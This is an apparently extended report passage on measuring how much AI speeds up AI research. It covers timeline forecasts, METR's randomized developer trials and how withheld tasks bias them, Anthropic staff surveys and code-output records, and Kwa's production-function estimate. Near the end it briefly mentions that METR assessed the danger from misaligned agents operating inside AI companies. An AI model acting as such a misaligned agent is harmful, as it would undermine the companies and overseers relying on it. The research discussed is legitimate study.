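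By June 2026 the two forecasts differed enough for even a rough measurement to help tell them apart, and Greenblatt said in advance how he would respond. If engineers were about three times as fast by then and AI usually completed tasks that take people several weeks, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%, multiplying the odds by about 2.8. His median would still be the start of 2031. If 2026 went as he expected, he would shift to slightly later dates. If AI was barely helping engineers even near the end of the year, he would shift to longer timelines.

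Greenblatt expected further delays, possibly of one to four years, between AI taking over engineering and AI being able to do nearly everything else. He also thought that engineers working ten times faster might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. These expectations may explain why the increase to 15% was not larger, even though the observation closely fits the fast timeline.

Greenblatt had separately forecast the speedup of overall AI progress earlier in 2025. He assumed that AI was already making progress 5% faster and would make it 3.6 times as fast once there was a superhuman coder, which he placed five years away at the existing pace. As in the uplift model, he assumed that the amount above 1x would grow exponentially between those two points. After accounting for AI speeding up its own development, he got 1.15x around the start of 2027 and 1.3x in the second half of that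 year. The amount above 1x doubles every ten or eleven months at first, about half as fast as Kokotajlo later assumed for coding.

By Greenblatt's own estimates, this forecast was soon out of date. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimated that AI was already speeding up overall progress by 1.15x to 1.2x at the start of April. He put coding uplift at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of the year. If these figures are right, the doubling time is about five months, the same as Kokotajlo's. But they are an outsider's best guesses, and if each could be off by 0.05, the doubling time could be anywhere from three and a half to ten months.

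### METR's forecasting pilot

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked about a much larger speedup. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The survey asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. The question covered growth from any source, including larger training runs, although both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

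Participants then answered again on the assumption that AI had reached certain levels by 2027.

| Assumption | Experts' chance of a tripled pace | Superforecasters' chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More than 50% | Much lower for some |

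The two groups' forecasts started far apart, but most of the gap closed once they assumed that AI could handle month-long projects. They seem to have disagreed mainly about how soon AI would become that capable, and much less about how likely a tripling would be afterwards. Success on RE-Bench changed their forecasts little because many participants already expected it by 2027, so its likelihood ratio was close to one.

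If the experts represented short timelines and the superforecasters long ones, a tripled pace would favor short timelines by a likelihood ratio of 2.5. This comparison is loose because METR didn't choose either group for its timelines. A tripling might also come too late to serve as an early test, because the experts generally took it to mean that AGI had arrived, though the superforecasters were split on that. METR called the results no more than suggestive because there were so few participants, and some of them differed by several orders of magnitude on certain questions.

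### Two kinds of long view

The superforecasters' 8% is one of the few figures from people who doubt that AI research will accelerate sharply. Other obvious sources would be the researcher Ege Erdil, the research organisation Epoch AI, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have argued that AI will transform the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. None of them seems to have published a forecast of how much AI would be speeding up AI research by 2026. Epoch has come closest with GATE, an economic model that includes the automation of AI research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034, but that date alone isn't enough to work out how large a speedup to expect before then.

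Without such figures, we can't calculate the likelihood ratio. We can check whether a speedup matches what Kokotajlo expected, but not how much it should surprise someone who expects AGI in 2045.

The speedup that someone with a long timeline predicts depends on why they expect AGI so late. They may expect AI to give researchers little help, perhaps because it fails at unfamiliar work or because checking its output takes up the time it saves. Or they may expect AI to help a great deal without bringing AGI much closer, because experiments still take time or because AGI needs abilities that faster coding does not supply. Newman's slow scenario, in which the search for breakthroughs is doubled, is an example of the second view.

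Greenblatt described a more extreme case in which current methods stall after AI has greatly accelerated engineering. Engineers then work several times faster for years, but overall progress barely speeds up. He also expected that once engineers were about three times as fast, but before full automation, some critics would claim that the feared intelligence explosion had already happened and had been harmless. He thought they would be wrong, because most people who expected an explosion had not predicted a massive acceleration at that stage.

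The following example, with invented probabilities, shows how a large coding uplift would affect a forecaster who takes all three views seriously.

| View | Chance before | Probability that coding uplift reaches 5x by a set date | Chance after it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | 25% | 70% | 46% |
| AGI late, and AI gives researchers little help | 37.5% | 5% | 5% |
| AGI late, although AI gives researchers a lot of help | 37.5% | 50% | 49% |

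The evidence favors the short view over the first kind of long view by 14 to 1, but over the second kind by only 1.4 to 1. The forecaster has nearly ruled out the possibility that AI gives little help, but still thinks AGI is slightly more likely to come late than early. To distinguish the short view from the second kind of long view, forecasters would have to see whether faster coding speeds up overall progress and whether the acceleration lasts.

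### The forecasts side by side

None of the forecasts below concerns task speedup.

| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | For when | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman's slow scenario | January 2025 | 2x in the search for breakthroughs | By 2035 | Labour uplift or faster software progress |
| Greenblatt | January 2025 | 20% chance of 10x | January 2027 | Labour uplift |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 1.5x, 3x, 4x | Early 2026, January 2027, March 2027 | Faster software progress |
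| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | 5x, 25x | March 2027, August 2027 in the scenario | Faster software progress |
| *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* | August 2025 | 3x: 20% chance (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Before 2029 | Overall acceleration from any cause |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | 1.15x, 1.3x | Turn of 2027, second half of 2027 | AI-attributable acceleration |
| Redwood Research, Greenblatt's expectation | November 2025 | 1.75x | End of 2026 | Coding uplift |
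| Redwood Research, path to powerful AI in March 2027 | November 2025 | Nearly 3x, about 5x | June 2026, September 2026 | Coding uplift |
| Lifland and colleagues, simple model with Kokotajlo's medians | August 2026 | 20x | May 2028 | Coding uplift |
| Erdil; Epoch AI; Narayanan and Kapoor | – | No dated figure found | – | – |

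## Controlled trials of developers working with and without AI

Researchers can measure task speedup with a randomised trial. They randomly choose which people or tasks get AI, so the two groups should differ on average only in whether they have it. The best-known trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower, and its successor showed that programmers willing to work without AI have become hard to find.

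### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a study METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers in the study regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

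Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and split longer work into pieces of up to two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss for each task then determined whether they could use AI. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. METR fixed the tasks before the coin toss because AI can lead people to write longer code or divide their work into more pieces, which raises counts of output even if they achieve no more.

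When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent revising the code after another developer reviewed it.

| | Time with AI compared with no AI | Equivalent task speedup |
|---|---|---|
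| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time with AI. Developers who had just spent weeks using the tools thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed with AI by about half. They could still tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it.

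The 19% comes from a regression. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by the developers' own forecasts those tasks also happened to be slightly harder. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI equals 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The logarithms make b a proportional change, so a few very long tasks don't dominate the result. A value of b near 0.17 means AI multiplies the time by e^0.17, or about 1.19. The developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so its result couldn't have influenced the forecasts.

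### Why AI might have slowed them down

The slowdown is puzzling because nobody had to use AI. A developer who noticed AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it. The most direct explanation is that they didn't notice. Another is that they accepted slower work because it was easier. Some developers found working with AI less tiring, though others noticed no difference. After the study ended, 69% kept using Cursor.

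Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including this overconfidence. Two others were that the developers already knew their projects very well and that the projects were large and complex. AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they had a lot of experience with, and several said it was most useful for work that was new to them. AI also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down, such as which odd-looking line of code had to stay to handle older data.

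The fifth explanation is that AI's work was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In the screen recordings that METR analysed, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but this didn't make up for the extra work. The study had so few developers that comparisons between groups of tasks can only suggest causes.

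The slowdown itself held up better when METR checked it. On tasks with usable recordings, METR found a slowdown of 25% using times from the recordings and 24% using times the developers reported. Developers used AI on only 3 of the 54 AI-forbidden tasks that METR checked. About 12% of tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study. When METR tried extreme assumptions about how long later corrections to those tasks would take, the slowdown ranged from 14% to 23%.

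### Objections to the first trial

Many critics thought the developers were still learning to use the tools. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that 56% of them had never used Cursor before. If Cursor takes months to master, the trial measured beginners. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks also made little difference.

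Only one developer in the trial reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer was faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI slowed this developer down, and the average effect for the two was close to zero. The trial therefore gives little support to a short learning curve, but it can't rule out a long one.

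The slowdown may have occurred because developers used AI to do more within each task, adding tests or polish they would otherwise have skipped. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, although a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the rest, and we would expect them to slow down more if this explanation were right.

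The objection that the setting was unusual is harder to answer. Becker and colleagues agree that AI might speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, and warn against applying the result to programming in general. A later reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimates how much this matters. The trial's confidence interval covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks, but not how results would vary with other people and projects. The reanalysis borrows typical differences between studies from medicine and economics, and puts the probability that AI slowed developers down on average across such settings at 66% to 79%. Under one set of assumptions, the average effect could range from 55% less time to 193% more. Nobody knows whether coding trials vary as much as those in medicine or economics, but a single trial can't show that they vary less.

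Becker and colleagues also considered whether people who relied heavily on AI had declined to take part. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to join another such study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and METR's reasons for not trusting them.

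| Group | Time with AI compared with no AI | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x |
| New recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

METR wrote these results as −18% and −4%, where a minus sign means that tasks took less time. The −18% is easy to confuse with the earlier 19% slowdown. *Vibe Coding (2026)*, a literature review, calls the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, although it had changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

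Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI helped. Each group's result differs more clearly from the first trial's, by a little over two standard errors, which chance alone would not often produce. But the second trial had different tasks and pay, and mostly different people. METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, based largely on conversations with them. It considered the trial's data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

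The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to join if they had to work without it on half their tasks, so the trial lost many of those who expected the most from AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

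METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who expect AI to save them many hours give up more by joining such a trial, and the lower rate compensated them less. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main reason developers were reluctant to join, but the pay cut makes it hard to tell how much of the change was due to AI.

### How withheld tasks hide a speedup

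Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would cut four of them to half an hour each and save no time on the other six, and the developer knows roughly which four.

| Tasks the developer submits | Total hours without AI | Total hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14 | 30% |
| All but three of the four that AI speeds up | 14 | 12.5 | 11% |
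| Only the six that AI doesn't speed up | 12 | 12 | None |

The coin toss works properly in every row, and the trial correctly measures AI's effect on the tasks included in it. But those tasks aren't a representative sample of the developer's work. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the 11% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 30%.

Developers can cause a similar bias after tasks are randomly assigned. If someone abandons a twenty-hour task on learning that AI is forbidden, that task is left out of the average time without AI, which makes working without AI look faster than it is. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

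Running several agents at once causes a different error. A developer might start an agent on one task, work on a second while it runs, and complete both in two hours. If they record two hours for each, the trial counts four hours and misses half the gain. METR considered this less serious than the missing tasks and people, but several developers said they didn't know how to report such time. Some also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, or that they chose different kinds of tasks now that they had agents.

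METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on AI's real effect on these developers. The size of the underestimate depends on how much work is missing and how much AI would have helped with it. If the new recruits' 4% time saving is right for the tasks they submitted, and those tasks make up two thirds of their work, measured in hours without AI, then doubling their speed on the missing third would raise their overall speedup from 1.04x to 1.24x. A tenfold speedup on that third, as in the developer's example of two hours instead of twenty, would raise it to about 1.5x. METR asked how many developers withheld tasks, which doesn't show what share of the work was missing. It believed that only a minority of tasks and people were affected, which would limit the bias.

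In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) examined the tasks that developers did submit. AI reduced the time taken by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. When TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable part of the data, the overall estimate rose to about 20%.

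TFD acknowledges that this correction is only a rough illustration. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference, and gave no confidence intervals. The correction also assumes that the missing tasks resemble the best of the submitted ones. If AI helps far more on the tasks developers held back than on those, even 20% is too low.

### Trials inside companies

Most earlier experiments found that AI helped, but they used either simpler tasks or looser measures of success. Becker and colleagues cite one in which developers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. Few professional tasks are so self-contained, and the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. Google ran a more realistic trial with nearly 100 of its engineers, who worked on a single task in the company's own development environment. They were about 21% faster with AI, according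 to Engineering Enablement's *How much does AI impact development speed?*

Companies can also randomise access to AI and observe people's normal work for months. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three such trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with a total of 4,867 developers. Those who had an AI tool that suggests code completions finished 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. According to MIT Sloan, one group at Microsoft went without the tool for seven months and one at Accenture for four months. The third company gave it to some teams up to six weeks before others.

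These trials randomised people rather than tasks, so nobody could keep particular tasks out of them. But they measured completed tasks by counting pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for review), and someone using AI may split the same work into more of them. The tools were also older than those in METR's trials. New hires gained the most, which fits METR's finding that AI helped least with code that people already knew well.

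Even an accurate measure of task speedup can overstate how much a company gains. In a non-randomised study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Developers' coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output rose by less. After firms adopted agents, reviewers took longer and asked for more corrections. METR's trials counted the time developers spent responding to reviews but not the time reviewers spent, so they would have missed part of this extra work.

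Researchers have little hope of averaging these results into one figure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity in the literature, and a typical study used about five of them. They concluded that AI can help developers, but that the evidence doesn't support a claim that holds regardless of context.

### Newer trials that avoid the refusal problem

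The largest trial of 2026, reported in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), randomised 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services company. It assigned 849 to work without AI and the rest to use either a weaker or a stronger set of models. To keep the first group without AI, the company removed everyone's existing AI tools without warning, and participants learned which group they were in only when they logged in. They then had seven hours for 14 programming tasks in an application whose code the company had never published.

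This prevents people from withholding tasks or leaving because they know they won't have AI. But the researchers measured how many requirements the code met, so the result can't be converted directly into a task speedup. They also excluded tasks that the strongest model could solve alone on its first attempt, which removes some of the work where AI would save the most time. Their registration, from August 2026, contains no results.

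Other researchers have stopped asking people to work entirely without AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Half had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, partly because the researchers doubted they could enforce a ban on AI. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but understood their code much less well. When they later had to extend it without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot users overall, and somewhat worse than chatbot users whose first version had been equally good. A trial that ends when the task is finished doesn't measure any time lost later to poor understanding. The results also may not apply to experts maintaining a large project, whose situation is very different from that of students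 building a new game.

METR's November 2026 pilot gave every participant AI and varied only the model. Participants all had the same task, so they couldn't withhold tasks where they expected AI to help most. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends comparing each new model with the previous one in this way, because people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI. If researchers did this for each generation, they could multiply the results to track how task speedup grows, even without knowing its original level.

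The chain would probably exaggerate the growth. AI developers train new models on the kinds of tasks that are easy to grade, and researchers pick the same kinds for trials. People also stop spending time on work that AI has already taken over, so further gains on it matter less. METR's pilot found a 1.8x speedup with Fable 5, but an export-control order cut off access to that model for two and a half weeks in June 2026, and developers' output barely fell. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports that developers who lost access merged almost as much work as before, though they mostly fell back on Opus 4.8, a later model than the one in METR's comparison.

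### What the trials imply for timelines

The slowdown in early 2025 surprised nearly everyone who had made a forecast, but it gave little evidence for short timelines over long ones, or the reverse. The forecasters in METR's trial predicted how much AI helped developers at the time, not when AGI would arrive. Someone who expects AGI late because AI gives little practical help would expect a result near zero. Someone with short timelines could expect the same result if they think most of the speedup comes shortly before AI can automate coding.

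Kokotajlo's simple model of coding uplift is an example. Running it backwards by 16 months from his 2x in August 2026 to the middle of METR's first trial, with his doubling time of five months, gives:

1 + (2 − 1) × 2^(−16/5) = 1.11x

His short timeline thus implies that AI was barely helping in April 2025. If an Automated Coder were fifteen years away, the corresponding doubling time would be three and a half years, and uplift would already have been almost 1.8x by then. So if uplift did reach 2x by August 2026, a low figure in early 2025 would favour the shorter timeline, because it would mean uplift had grown faster.

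The trials alone can't establish that growth. Kokotajlo's figure concerns all software engineering at an AI company, while METR measured short tasks by volunteers on open-source projects. An AI company's engineers may gain more because they write more new code and know the tools better. They may also gain less, because they spend much of their time on work that no coding trial includes. METR's second trial points to improvement since the first, but its missing tasks make the rate impossible to calculate. The bias from missing tasks grows as AI improves, because people who gain more from AI have more reason to stay out of the trial, so a series of such trials could show almost no growth while the real speedup was rising quickly.

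Developers in the first trial reported a 1.25x speedup when the measured figure was 0.84x, so a company whose staff report a small speedup may have none. If people always overestimate by that same factor of 1.5, a reported 4x speedup would still mean a real one of about 2.7x. If they overestimate by more as they rely more on AI, the real speedup could be much lower. METR's second trial doesn't show which is right, because the missing tasks make its measured speedup too uncertain to compare with developers' estimates.

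## Staff surveys and work records from AI companies

METR's trials mostly studied volunteers on open-source projects, but the forecasts are about AI companies, whose staff get the newest models first and use them all day. The evidence from inside those companies consists of staff estimates of how much AI helps them and records of work, such as how much code a company merges into its products. Anthropic has published both, and its figures are much larger than any measured in the trials.

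### What Anthropic asked its staff

| Model | Respondents | Reported productivity compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| A model before Opus 4.6 | A small group of heavy users | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Mean 2.5x |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130, from across the research teams | Median about 4x |
| Models in use in autumn 2026 | Informal reports | About 12x |

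Anthropic published the early figures in system cards, the reports it issues with new models. The card for Opus 4.6 gave a mean gain of 152%, or about 2.5x. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the poll behind the 4x, and Cotra mentions the 12x. wunan, a LessWrong user, passed on a comment whose writer suspected that the heavy users' answers were inflated, because at face value they would mean that even *AI 2027* had underestimated progress.

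The figures rise steeply, but Anthropic changed the sample, the question and the type of average between surveys. With only 16 people, one very high answer can raise the mean a lot. If fifteen people said 2x and one said 10x, the mean would be 2.5x, the same as the Opus 4.6 result. Chance may also explain why the mean was lower for Opus 4.6 than for an older model, since the older model is unlikely to have been more useful.

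In its 2025 *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked people how Claude affected their productivity and offered bands such as 20% to 40% more done in the same time. In March 2026 it asked how much output people produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. That condition excludes work that people take on only because AI has made it easy. Anyone who applied the condition strictly would report the speedup on their old mix of work, which is usually lower than labour uplift. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff instead tend to report how much longer their current tasks would take without AI, which gives a higher figure. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below 4x, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Anthropic still thought it plausible that many of its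 technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

Anthropic also asks small groups of staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. In February 2026, answers from 16 people were its main evidence that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, found serious problems with the survey. The lowest possible answer was a chance of less than 50% within three months, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. The questionnaire also began by telling staff that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which might have influenced their answers.

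Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

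One of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to the software around it. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it questioned the respondents further, but it did not do so this time. Staff said the model was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, verifying its work and understanding the company's priorities. These answers are compatible with a large productivity gain, because a model can save its users a lot of time without being able to do anyone's whole job.

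### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked them how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth to them, their team or their managers (value). The median gain was 3x in speed and between 1.4x and 2x in value, depending on how METR worded the value question.

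Gains in speed and gains in value differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and AI makes their core work 1.5 times as fast. They spend 32 hours on core work and finish what used to take 48. In the other eight hours, they use AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand but are worth only as much as 12 hours of ordinary work. The week's output would have taken 128 hours without AI, a speed gain of 3.2x, but it is worth only as much as 60 hours of ordinary work, a value gain of 1.5x.

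Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it was presumably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. METR considers value much closer to what matters for AI progress, though it is harder to estimate.

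METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that the staff knew about its first trial, in which developers overestimated their own speed, and corrected for it. But they may have corrected too much, or AI may help less with their work. METR also examined seven people who put their gain in value at 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. In another case, it thought agents were doing an impressive amount of work, though this probably increased quantity more than value.

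Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may contain too many enthusiasts. As a check, METR asked respondents what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. That roughly fits a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit.

METR also asked for the gain in value at three dates, using the same wording each time. The median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The amount above 1x doubled about every seven months during the first year, compared with every two months in Anthropic's surveys and every five in Kokotajlo's forecast. The answers for 2026 and 2027 imply a doubling time of about 20 months, so respondents expected growth to slow, while forecasters with short timelines expected it to continue or speed up. However,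 respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, and METR's trial found that AI was slowing some developers down around March 2025.

### What a true 4x would mean for timelines

Greenblatt responded to the 4x figure in a piece published by Redwood Research. If he believed that Anthropic's labour uplift was 4x, his median forecast for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to 1.3, and his median for AI that matches people at AI research would move from five years away to 2.5. His forecasts would change mostly because a model able to help so much must be closer to those milestones than he had thought, and only a little because of faster research.

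He considered 4x very unlikely. His rough guess was 1.55x for research labour as a whole and 1.75x for research engineering. He thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would also put the gain closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

METR's survey gives another reason for doubt, because its respondents' gain in value was between about half and two thirds of their gain in speed. If Anthropic's 4x is really a gain in speed and the same proportion applies, the gain in value would be 1.9x to 2.7x, before any correction for optimism.

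A survey result of 4x is therefore much weaker evidence for short timelines than a true speedup of 4x would be. Staff who work 4x faster with AI would probably report about 4x, but so might staff who work only 1.5x faster, if they compare their current tasks with doing the same tasks by hand. Suppose the survey had a 60% chance of giving 4x if the true speedup were 4x, and a 30% chance if it were 1.5x. The result would then only double the odds of a 4x speedup relative to a 1.5x one.

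Greenblatt thought better measurements could resolve this. He would shorten his timelines if the speedup proved much higher than he expected, and guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it proved much lower. He also expected credible measurements to somewhat change the minds of people who doubt that AI will become highly capable within ten years. He proposed asking employees who understand the different definitions of uplift and are interested in forecasting, even if they aren't representative. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge company-wide gains more objectively.

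### Records of code and agents

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The number had stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer stretches. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

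Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. But Claude itself judges which sessions succeed, and the rate can change if staff start giving Claude different work.

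Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that agents that staff use interactively worked six hours in August for every hour worked by an employee. They also followed individual employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase in output doesn't come only from a change in who works there. Some of it could still be due to timing, if people take up new tools when they have more work to do.

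An hour of an agent's time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a person's, and people have to decide what to do with the results. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck and say staff are building tools to monitor agents. Anthropic has the same problem with reviewing code, and its employees have more new ideas than it can pursue. Amdahl's law predicts such bottlenecks, because when some steps speed up, the remaining steps limit overall progress.

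Other companies may have gained more or less than Anthropic. Greenblatt's April estimate of coding uplift was the same for OpenAI as for Anthropic. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot that METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but METR assessed the danger from misaligned agents inside the companies, not how much those agents speed up research.

### What eight times as much code implies

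In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR calculated the labour uplift implied by an eightfold rise in code. This was Kwa's own analysis, and some colleagues disagreed with it. Kwa assumed that coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. With a Cobb–Douglas production function, these assumptions give a labour uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8x.

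Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work. With σ for the elasticity of substitution and g for how many times faster people code with AI, the equations are:

labour uplift = (0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

growth in code = g^σ ÷ labour uplift^(σ−1)

Setting the growth in code to eight gives both the coding speedup and the labour uplift for each value of σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed with AI | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
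|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.6x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.1x |

The labour uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers have little use for more of it and spend less time coding. They would write eight times as much only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a fourfold speedup is enough to produce eight times as much. Kwa notes that these effects happen to cancel almost exactly when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, close to the figure Anthropic reported.

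The rise in code is also evidence about whether research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If it did, and coding had taken up half of researchers' time, they could never have more than doubled their code, because every extra line would need a matching amount of other work. An eightfold rise in useful code would rule that case out. In that case, coding ten times faster would speed up overall progress by only about 26%, so ruling it out would remove one reason to expect little from faster coding.

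The share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters more. Under Cobb–Douglas, eight times as much code implies a labour uplift of 1.9x if coding took up 30% of their time and 4.3x if it took up 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable.

The calculation also depends on whether the extra code is worth as much as the old. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than critical code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's result to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines (uncertainty range 1.2 to 2.6). If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code has grown only about 4.4-fold, and labour uplift is between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more of the increase. AI was already writing most of the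 code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, but output rose to eight times the old level by the second quarter of 2026.

Some of the new code may also add little to research, and researchers may spend too much time producing it because they enjoy working with AI. One reader of Kwa's note commented that AI let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

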